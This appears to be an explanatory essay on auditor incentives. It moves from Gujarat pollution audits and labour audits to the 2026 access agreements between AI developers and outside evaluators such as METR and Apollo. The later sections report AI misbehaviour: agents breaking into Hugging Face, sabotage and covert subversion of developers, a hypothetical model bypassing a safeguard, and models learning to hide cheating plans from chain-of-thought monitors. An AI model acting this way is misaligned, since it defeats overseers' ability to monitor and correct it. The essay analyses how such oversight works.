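Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system. This is strong evidence that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character, and that the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors. However, the comparison uses only what auditors reported. A similar comparison that also uses the back-checks finds a difference in the same direction, but it is less precise and not statistically significant.

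### The effect on pollution

A survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. This is a substantial fall because readings varied so widely. For one common measure of organic pollution in water, the standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre, while the legal limit was 30.

Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

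The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The plants that cut their pollution were the dirtiest ones, and many of them seem to have remained over the limits. The Board's penalties probably explain this, because an honest report exposed mainly the worst polluters to severe punishment. When the Board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the Board threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases.

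The Board had not always used the audits. Manufacturers complained in court that the scheme was useless because the Board never did anything with the reports (Harvard Kennedy School, 2016). In 2010 the High Court kept the scheme and ordered the Board to act on the reports. The manufacturers' complaint was partly fair, but the Board had little reason to act on figures it believed were false.

### What the experiment cannot separate

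The plants in the new system got random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. In terms of the condition, the researchers lowered q and raised p and R at once. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor who wants to be rehired still gains from a reputation for leniency.

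The evidence on two parts of the new system, accuracy pay and back-checks, is weaker. When accuracy pay began in 2010, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a steady decline. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, provided that nothing else changed at the same time. Auditors in the old system also reported more accurately after one of their plants was back-checked, which the researchers treat as tentative evidence that back-checks alone improve accuracy.

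The old system in Gujarat was also close to a worst case, because many auditors were selling reports for less than the cost of taking the measurements. The same reforms would probably achieve less where auditors already take them. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate, based mostly on assumptions about the harm from pollution, that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

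In 2012 the Board approved random assignment, a preset fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and it introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped pay for the study. India's national government has since adopted part of the idea by assigning auditors at random under its 2025 audit rules, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

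Critics think the national rules do not go far enough. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that auditors will also need a central pool of fees, so that the companies they audit do not pay them directly. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that the rules do not correct the underlying incentives. This worry seems reasonable, because a company that cannot choose its auditor can still pay late or dispute the bill, although this gives it much less leverage than being able to hire someone else.

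### Who pays for labour audits

Clothing brands and other buyers often pay for audits of the factories that supply them, so researchers can compare these audits with ones the factories paid for themselves. Duflo and colleagues therefore slightly overstated the case in 2013 when they wrote that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every audit market they knew of.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company, which they agreed not to name, carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009, about 70% of them in China. The auditors checked each factory against a code of conduct on subjects such as child labour, working hours, wages and fire safety, and recorded an average of 6.5 violations.

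The researchers compared audits of the same factory at different times, so permanent differences between factories could not explain the results. They also controlled for factors including the year, the size of the audit team and the number of earlier audits.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| Factory or its agent paid, rather than the buyer | 0.6 fewer (8%) |
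| Team included someone who had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member | 0.14 more |
| Longest-serving member had more years at the company | More, by a shrinking amount |
| A member had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| All-female team, rather than all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, rather than all-male | 0.43 more |

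The payment result fits the Gujarat experiment, but the effect is much smaller, possibly because paying for an audit gave factories less control over it. The buyer nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that disliked a report probably had less power to replace the auditor than a plant in Gujarat did.

This study is also weaker evidence, because nobody assigned payers or auditors at random. Interviewees told the researchers that buyers' decisions about who paid did not depend on a factory's violations, and that the company staffed audits mainly by language and availability. These accounts make the comparison more credible but do not rule out other differences.

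A bigger problem is that the labour audits had no back-checks, so the data cannot show whether an auditor who recorded more violations was more thorough or just pickier. Violation counts also don't show whether a missed problem was serious. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Karachi met a respected labour standard. A few weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows.

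One possible explanation for the results on gender is that female workers, who are the majority in many factories in these industries, speak more openly to female auditors. The researchers could not test this because they had no data on each factory's workforce. They also cite evidence that women follow rules more strictly in some organisations. The difference between mixed and all-female teams was too small to be meaningful.

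A brand that pays for an audit wants to know about dangers that might embarrass it, but may not want the public to know about them. *Beyond social audits in supply chains* (Bengtsen, 2020) argues that private audits have failed and that supply chains need monitors outside the brands' control. Bengtsen is an investigative journalist who does this kind of monitoring himself, but he mostly agrees with the objection that private audits are too entrenched to replace.

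### Do long relationships help?

An auditor who returns every year knows where the records are and which machines broke last time. Staff may also speak more frankly to someone they trust. Managers at several auditing companies told Short and colleagues that sending the same people back could make an audit quicker and so cheaper. Duflo and her co-authors accept that assignments longer than a year may suit complicated clients, such as a company whose accounts take months to understand.

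The labour audits suggest that auditing experience and familiarity with a client have opposite effects. Teams with longer service and more training recorded more violations, while teams with a member who already knew the factory recorded slightly fewer. If familiarity mainly helped auditors find problems, we would expect teams that had it to record more violations.

This effect is small and less secure than the one for payment. It is no longer statistically significant when the researchers exclude either single-auditor visits or each factory's first audit. A returning auditor may go easy on managers she likes, or may keep checking the same things and miss new problems. She may also persuade the manager to unblock a fire exit on the spot without recording it, which would help the workers but make her audit look less thorough in the data. For a simple factory inspection, a new auditor is probably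 more useful than a familiar one. For a client that takes a year to understand, familiarity could easily matter more.

Making clients change auditors regularly is a popular remedy that does little about selection, because clients still choose the replacement. California requires companies to change auditors every six years for checks on their greenhouse gas reports. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and auditors there were still filing false reports, presumably because each new client wanted a lenient auditor as much as the last one did.

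Who can end the relationship matters more than how long it lasts. A regulator could appoint an auditor for a non-renewable six-year term, which would give the auditor time to learn the business and no renewal to seek. The auditor might still hope for a job with the client afterwards, so the regulator would probably need to ban that too. National audit offices already recommend similar protection for their own heads, with long fixed terms and rules that make it hard for the government to remove them.

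### Donors, publicity and lawsuits

An external monitor has no contract with the monitored party, so it cannot lose one by publishing its findings. It still needs an audience and money, usually from donors. There is much less evidence on how this affects its work than there is on hired auditors, and none of it is comparable to the Gujarat experiment.

Donors rarely have a reason to want a particular company cleared. They are more likely to influence which subjects a monitor investigates. If a foundation pays for work on deforestation but not on wages, a group that hears about unpaid sawmill workers may not investigate. Everything the group publishes could be accurate, and readers would have no way of noticing the omission. A donor may also want to protect an ally. For example, an aid ministry that has praised a government's reforms may prefer not to pay for a report saying they failed.

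The same condition applies if V is the next grant rather than the next contract. A group that gets 80% of its income from one donor risks far more by annoying that donor than a group funded equally by five donors risks by annoying one of them. But writing applications and accounts for five donors takes time that a small group could have spent on monitoring.

Short grants can also end before a monitor can check whether its findings led to changes. Suppose a group receives money for 18 months, spends the first four hiring and training, and publishes its findings in month 12. If the ministry replies in month 20, the staff have already left and nobody can check whether the ministry kept its promises. However honest it is, such a group may publish plenty of findings but verify almost no changes. It also keeps losing experienced staff, which the labour audits suggest would reduce what it finds.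 External monitoring in Cameroon rose and fell with a European grant, which suggests that such work depends heavily on project money.

The need for publicity can push an external monitor to be harsh, whereas a hired auditor is tempted to be lenient. If a group visits 40 logging sites and finds illegal felling at three, only those three will interest newspapers and donors. But readers need the results from all 40 to judge how common illegal logging is, so a group that reports only the three can mislead them even if everything it says is true.

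Fear of being wrong limits how much watchdog groups exaggerate, since one bad mistake can destroy a group's reputation. It does less to correct how they choose sites and stories. Bengtsen thinks outside watchdogs are becoming more professional, but he calls civil society's efforts fragmented and wants monitoring that covers supply chains systematically. That would take steady funding for visits on which monitors often find nothing.

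Legal threats, by contrast, discourage publication. In another invented example, a group with an annual budget of $300,000 has good evidence that a company bribed an official, and the company threatens to sue. The group expects it would win, but its defense would cost $150,000 that it could not recover. It puts the chance of a lawsuit at 20%, so the expected cost of publishing is $30,000, a tenth of its budget, and an actual lawsuit would use up half the budget. The group may leave out the company's name or drop the finding, even though it is true.

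Outsiders are unlikely to discover this omission because they do not know what the group found. A regulator can back-check an auditor's reading at a known outlet on a known date, but it cannot easily check an investigation that never became public. External monitors may face less pressure from the monitored party than hired auditors do and still leave out information readers would want.

Some of the remedies for hired auditors could also work here. Several donors could pay into a common fund that makes five-year grants, covers legal costs and lets the groups it supports choose their subjects. Those groups could publish a list of every site they visited, including those where they found nothing, and let another group recheck a random sample. Someone would still have to decide which groups get the money, and the groups would have reason to stay on good terms with whoever decides.

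## Agreements between AI developers and outside evaluators

AI developers choose which outsiders examine them, sometimes pay those outsiders, and decide what they can see. Evaluators such as the research organisation METR are therefore agreement-based monitors, with whatever rights they can negotiate. Between 2023 and late 2026, evaluators won considerably better terms from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. But progress was uneven, and the two companies signed different agreements after making nearly the same promise in September 2026.

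### From non-disclosure to partial publication

METR first tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no formal expectation that the results would affect release decisions. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, could test early versions of GPT-4 but not the version that OpenAI released, and it could not fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). METR later said that this work should not be called an audit.

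By 2025 evaluators had more access to models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (copies saved during training) as well as the final release candidates. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the company's agreements with government evaluators in the United States and Britain as voluntary.

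Evaluators need information and time as well as access to a model, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators often lack all three. An evaluator who can query a finished model freely may still not know how the developer trained it or what the developer's own tests found. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. It also lists independent judgement among the features of a good assessment, but under its approach the developer still decides when to bring in assessors and how deep their assessment goes.

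Anthropic went further in 2025, when it asked METR to review a report on the risk that Claude might sabotage the company's work. It gave METR internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees, according to METR (2025). For a similar review in March 2026, METR received the unredacted report and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope (METR, 2026). A reviewer who has read the original can tell readers of the redacted version whether the missing material matters.

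METR's *Updates* page lists five such reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Reports on more intrusive work were shared less widely. Also in March 2026, a METR employee finished three weeks of simulated attacks on the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, and METR (2026) says that only some of the employee's colleagues received even a redacted version.

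OpenAI imposed tighter terms that summer. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but had an escort on site and could not take their OpenAI devices off the premises. They wrote 61 pages for OpenAI and agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

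OpenAI had a good security reason to keep some details private, but not to hide that a passage was missing. METR and Redwood at least told readers about the restriction, whereas the papers on the Danish drug trials did not mention the sponsors' rights.

OpenAI gave outsiders even less time to examine its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

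### The September pledges and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that day that OpenAI would do the same, using the phrase "employee-like access".

This phrase is vague, because an accountant and a model trainer at the same company can have access to very different files. METR gave a more useful definition in October, quoted in Mother Jones, under which evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. An outsider looking for signs of sabotage would then see what the company's own sabotage researchers see, and the two sides would not need to negotiate access to unrelated files such as payroll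 records.

Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Clubic reports that the signatories agreed to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. The companies made their promise to the White House, so it does not give METR or anyone else a right of access to the companies.

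ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI later presented its agreements with evaluators as support for its commitments under the accord. The newsletter thezvi points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge when presenting the agreements. This matters because the accord seems much easier to satisfy than the pledge. A company could reasonably call a six-week project an independent assessment of its safety controls, but it would struggle to call it employee-like access.

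### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. They sort evaluators into three tiers, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out:

- Tier one evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Tier two evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, and they can challenge the redactions in public.
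- Tier three evaluators have similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR is the only one.

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models are off limits. Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but Clubic reports that the company generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when an assessment needs them.

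With this access, METR doesn't have to make most of the item-by-item data requests that limited the academics in Meta's election research. A METR employee who can search internal systems may find a problem that nobody at Anthropic thought to mention. METR still can't see the excluded categories, though, so it could miss a risk that depends on a model's architecture.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. As a hypothetical example, METR might report that Claude bypassed a named safeguard in 14 of 200 tests. If Anthropic removed the safeguard's name, METR might say the redaction was justified, since the name would help an attacker. If Anthropic removed the number 14, METR could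 say that the redaction hid information readers need, so they would know to ask about it.

The value of this right depends on how narrow the categories are and who decides what falls within them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* gives customer data, privileged legal material and architecture as examples of what Anthropic can remove. METR does not normally see these anyway. Disputes seem more likely over computing power and training, which Anthropic also considers commercially sensitive and which bear directly on how dangerous a model might be.

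Tier one gives Anthropic a veto. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A veto is easier to justify here than almost anywhere else, because a careless sentence about biological weapons could do harm. But redacting dangerous details would deal with that risk, and a veto also lets Anthropic block embarrassing conclusions that contain no such details.

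Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights once the review is finished. According to Clubic, newer partners start with fewer rights so that Anthropic can check their competence and their ability to keep information confidential. This is reasonable for a company with real secrets, but it means that the company SecureBio is reviewing also decides whether to expand its rights, which gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable even if no money is involved.

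The terms for METR were at least partly the result of negotiation. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, so it is hard to know what changed Anthropic's mind.

Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR works inside Anthropic because the company agreed to it.

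METR's team also works under enforceable agreements, and Infobae reports that the rest of METR, including colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, cannot see its work. Under METR's own confidentiality policy, which it described in February 2026, staff should comment on developers only from public information, and even confirming that METR lacks access to something can be a slip. METR needs such rules for developers to trust it, but they also mean that its silence about a company is not a sign that it found nothing wrong there.

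### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the safety or inner workings of AI models. The agreements cover separate work on different terms, which the newsletter thezvi quotes at length.

Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. OpenAI will provide selected models, including unreleased ones, as well as training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, and records from its monitoring systems. This amounts to up to 24 person-months of work, far more than the researchers had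 for the Hugging Face investigation.

Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and what readers can check. This is a big improvement on the summer pilot. But "confidential information" sounds broader than Anthropic's narrow, predefined categories, and much of what happens inside an AI company is confidential. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

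METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. It can test relevant checkpoints, read records of the model's behaviour and set its own priorities, but it cannot choose a different run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

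Studying a single run could still be informative, particularly if it produced OpenAI's most capable model, but the findings may not apply to other runs. If OpenAI knows before signing that one run went well and another went badly, it could offer the first, and even an honest report on that run could make the public too optimistic. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose this run for that reason, and the largest run is a natural place to start. Letting METR choose the run, or picking one at random from several large runs, would remove the doubt.

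Transluce has six weeks to examine the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so the most important problems Transluce finds may be in models whose results it cannot publish.

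OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment with broader access, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027. As with SecureBio's possible promotion, an evaluator in this position will soon need the company's goodwill.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will monitor training runs and help OpenAI find and fix problems. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping to debug them puts Goodfire in a poor position to tell the public whether they are sound.

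### When an employee is the source

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two weeks in August. If Apollo finds the gap in the records, it can publish the finding without OpenAI's help. If Apollo can't access the records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the gap. If OpenAI refuses, readers learn that it refused to confirm something, but not whether the engineer was wrong or the company would rather not say she was right.

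Some rule of this kind is defensible, because employees misremember, repeat rumours and hold grudges, and a careful evaluator would look for a second source anyway. The rule does the most harm where no document exists, for example if a manager told staff in a meeting to ignore an alert. Evaluators interview people largely to learn about undocumented events like this.

OpenAI also controls which employees Apollo can talk to freely. It approves a list of staff, and if anyone else contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list. That helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask for, but does little for an employee who wants to report a problem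 without her managers finding out.

### Did OpenAI keep the pledge?

Critics have faulted the terms of OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Thezvi adds that no evaluator will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the research teams, and that it dictated different terms to each evaluator. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not neutral, but its account of the terms largely matches the others.

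OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, and says it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, says the evaluators will have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company says that it developed the procedures with input from the evaluators and that it wants to balance access against security and confidentiality.

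The security argument deserves some weight. AI companies worry that evaluators could pass secrets to competitors, and evaluators can be targets for thieves. METR reported two security incidents of its own in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they systematically probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. A company whose agents had just broken into someone else's servers had extra reason to be careful about who could access its own systems.

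But security does not explain all the limits. The METR team at Anthropic also handles valuable secrets, and Anthropic manages that risk with its own hardware, an information barrier inside METR and a short list of forbidden subjects. An evaluator can also hear an employee's complaint in private without leaking anything. OpenAI's November terms fall short of "employee-like access" in any ordinary sense, though they are still much better than what METR had in 2023. thezvi makes the same criticism but also calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable.

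Anthropic has not given all its outside evaluators employee-level access either. In September it announced that the consultancy Accenture would act as an embedded evaluator with access "comparable to an employee's", though it said the details were still being worked out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. A month later it described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

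### The terms compared

Press accounts of these agreements do not say how either side could end one early.

| Agreement | Access | Scope | Publication | Pay | Length; early termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic with METR, early work | Limited; early versions only of GPT-4 | Informal pilots | None outside the companies | Compute credits and free model access | Neither given |
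| OpenAI with METR and Redwood, July 2026 | Code, documents, some staff; escorted on site | Monitoring system | Broad summary; evaluators could not disclose redactions | No developer funding for METR; Redwood not given | Three weeks; not given |
| Anthropic with SecureBio | Limited, tier one | One chapter of a risk report | Needs approval | Not given | Neither given |
| Anthropic with Accenture | Limited at first; employee-level planned | Simulated attacks, alignment, safeguards | More limited than METR's | Anthropic pays for first phase | Neither given |
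| Anthropic with METR | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams | Risks, incidents and practices | No veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly | No developer funding; free model access | Neither given |
| OpenAI with Apollo | Selected models, data, records and staff | Four claims about covert subversion | Two reports; confidential material redacted | Not given | Four months; not given |
| OpenAI with METR, November 2026 | Checkpoints, training and monitoring records | One training run | Findings, after redaction | No developer funding; free model access | Neither given |
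| OpenAI with Transluce | Selected models, tests, documents and staff | OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing on internal-only models | Not given | Six weeks; not given |
| OpenAI with Goodfire | "Deep access" to models and systems | Monitoring and debugging training | Some findings; main audience is OpenAI | Not given | Neither given |

METR's agreement with Anthropic has the strongest terms in the table on both access and publication. METR can publish findings that Anthropic would rather keep quiet, but the reported terms do not require Anthropic to respond to them.

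The table also shows how much one evaluator's rights can vary between clients. METR can examine risks, incidents and practices at Anthropic, but only one training run at OpenAI. If METR publishes more criticism of Anthropic next year, the reason may only be that it had more access there. Ranking the companies by the number of problems METR reports would therefore penalise the company that gave it more access.

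### Fees, donors and other business

METR says it takes no funding from the big AI developers. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropies and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. However, it accepts free access to the companies' models. This saves it money and, more importantly, makes much of its work possible.

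The condition under which an auditor benefits from reporting a finding also applies to METR, but METR risks losing access rather than a fee. A METR employee who thinks a harsh report might end the arrangement has a motive to soften it, even though a foundation pays her salary. METR's right to complain publicly about redactions works against this pressure, and Anthropic would get bad publicity if it expelled evaluators just after they had criticised it.

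David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics argue that METR is not really independent of Anthropic because the company has ties to the AI safety movement, from which METR emerged. Separate funding does not answer this objection, since people can share friends and assumptions without exchanging money. It is less clear which way any bias would run, because people who worry a lot about AI may be quick to believe that a model is dangerous, or may trust a company whose leaders share their worries. Reviewers with a different outlook could check for bias by reassessing some of the same evidence, but they would need the same access.

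Accenture has more conventional conflicts of interest. Anthropic pays it directly for the first phase of its evaluation work, although under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend financially on the company they examine. The two companies also have a much larger business relationship. In December 2025 they announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, according to Anthropic (2025). Each now expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation and related safety work over five years.

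Suppose, with invented figures, that the evaluation contract is worth $20 million to Accenture and its other Claude business is worth $500 million. If a damning report raised the chance of losing the other business by one percentage point, it would cost Accenture $5 million on average, a quarter of the evaluation fee. Accenture would have this incentive even if nobody at Anthropic threatened anything. Being caught hiding a serious danger would also badly damage Accenture's reputation with other clients, including AI developers it hopes to evaluate. But without regular rechecks by someone else, the chance of being caught may be small.

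Thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a firm may find it awkward to embarrass a client if it knows the client might return with a better offer.

Anthropic thinks the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for evaluation. Like the central fund in Gujarat, this would mean that companies no longer paid their evaluators directly, but Anthropic and OpenAI would still choose them. Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified evaluators, but a fund could at least require companies to choose from a shortlist it drew up.

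Common standards would also help evaluators bargain. A company that can choose between several evaluators can favour those that ask for less, so an evaluator that insists on private interviews may lose the work to one that doesn't. In October METR proposed that developers should allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. If all the main evaluators insisted on these terms, a developer could no longer avoid them by choosing a different evaluator. Apollo's agreement now provides for openness about redactions but not for private interviews with anyone who wants to talk.

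### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Even with excellent terms, an outside evaluator depends on employees being willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, while it was negotiating with evaluators. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators.

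The three researchers say the stated reasons were a pretext. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor how its AI agents reason. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

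OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders describe a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter outlined. They say the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it will not discuss the details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

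Both accounts are consistent with OpenAI having dismissed at least two of the researchers over what they told outsiders. They differ on whether the disclosures broke the rules and whether they were the true reason for the dismissals. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute.

Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, so the worst of what they feared did not happen. But Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them employee-like access. All three regard the November terms as a retreat from the pledge.

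The letter also warned that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on the researchers' former colleagues, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Its staff know that someone whose job was to talk to METR lost that job, but they do not know what he did wrong. Employees who are unsure what is allowed may decide to say as little as possible.

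The approved list may reassure the people on it, who can show that OpenAI allowed them to speak, but it probably makes everyone else more cautious. The attestation rule adds to the problem, because if Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm something that only four people knew, OpenAI can make a good guess at who mentioned it. Anthropic has encouraged staff to share information with METR's team, which should make such conversations easier, but nobody has yet tested how it would react to an employee who shared something seriously damaging.

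No one has measured the effect at either company. OpenAI's evaluators could start by reporting how many employees outside the approved list tried to contact them, how many of those attempts led to a conversation, and how often OpenAI declined to attest to what the evaluators had heard.

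## What AI developers have done with outside findings

AI companies have corrected some of their publications after outsiders objected, but it is much harder to show that outside objections have led them to change their models or safeguards. The best record comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to help cause a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research. METR classes its objections as minor, significant or critical, and a critical objection would probably overturn Anthropic's conclusion. In its first three reviews, METR raised no critical objections and agreed that the risk was low.

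### Objections that METR dropped

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was practice for possible later obligations under Anthropic's own safety policy. Anthropic released it alongside a review by METR. Before publication, METR commented on a draft, Anthropic revised it, and METR removed the objections that no longer applied. The two organisations did much the same in March and May 2026.

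| Review | Objections before revision | Objections after revision | Net fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| October 2025 | 23 (6 significant) | 12 (3 significant) | 48% |
| March 2026 | 23 (8 significant) | 15 (6 significant) | 35% |
| May 2026 | 9 (5 significant) | 7 (4 significant) | 22% |

METR reports the 2025 totals in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The 2026 totals are the objections counted in the final reviews plus those that METR lists as removed.

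The falling percentages do not show that Anthropic became less responsive. The pilot lasted more than two months and went through several revisions, whereas Anthropic revised its next report within three weeks. The 2025 figure is also a net one, since some of the 12 remaining objections were new. Anthropic must therefore have dealt with more than 11 of the original 23. In May, METR removed two objections because it expected Anthropic to make changes that METR had not yet seen.

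METR (2026) wrote in March that it expected Anthropic's public report to match the revised draft in content, and promised an updated review if any differences materially affected its opinions. METR (2026) made a similar promise in May. METR lists no further review of either report in its updates up to November, which is mild evidence that Anthropic made the expected changes.

A developer may respond to an outside finding by revising its argument without changing its practices. In March, METR dropped an objection that Anthropic had not explained why poisoned training data would struggle to compete with ordinary data. A better explanation helps readers judge the risk, but Anthropic could have supplied one without changing how it protects its training data.

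Anthropic could also have vetoed the March and May reviews. It let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so readers would probably have noticed if one had never appeared. According to METR, the publication process led to one small rewording in March and no redactions in May.

### Two corrections that trace to METR

The clearest effect of METR's work concerns models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. Anthropic can read this text for signs that a model is planning something it should not. But if training penalises a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to leave out the plan and still cheat.

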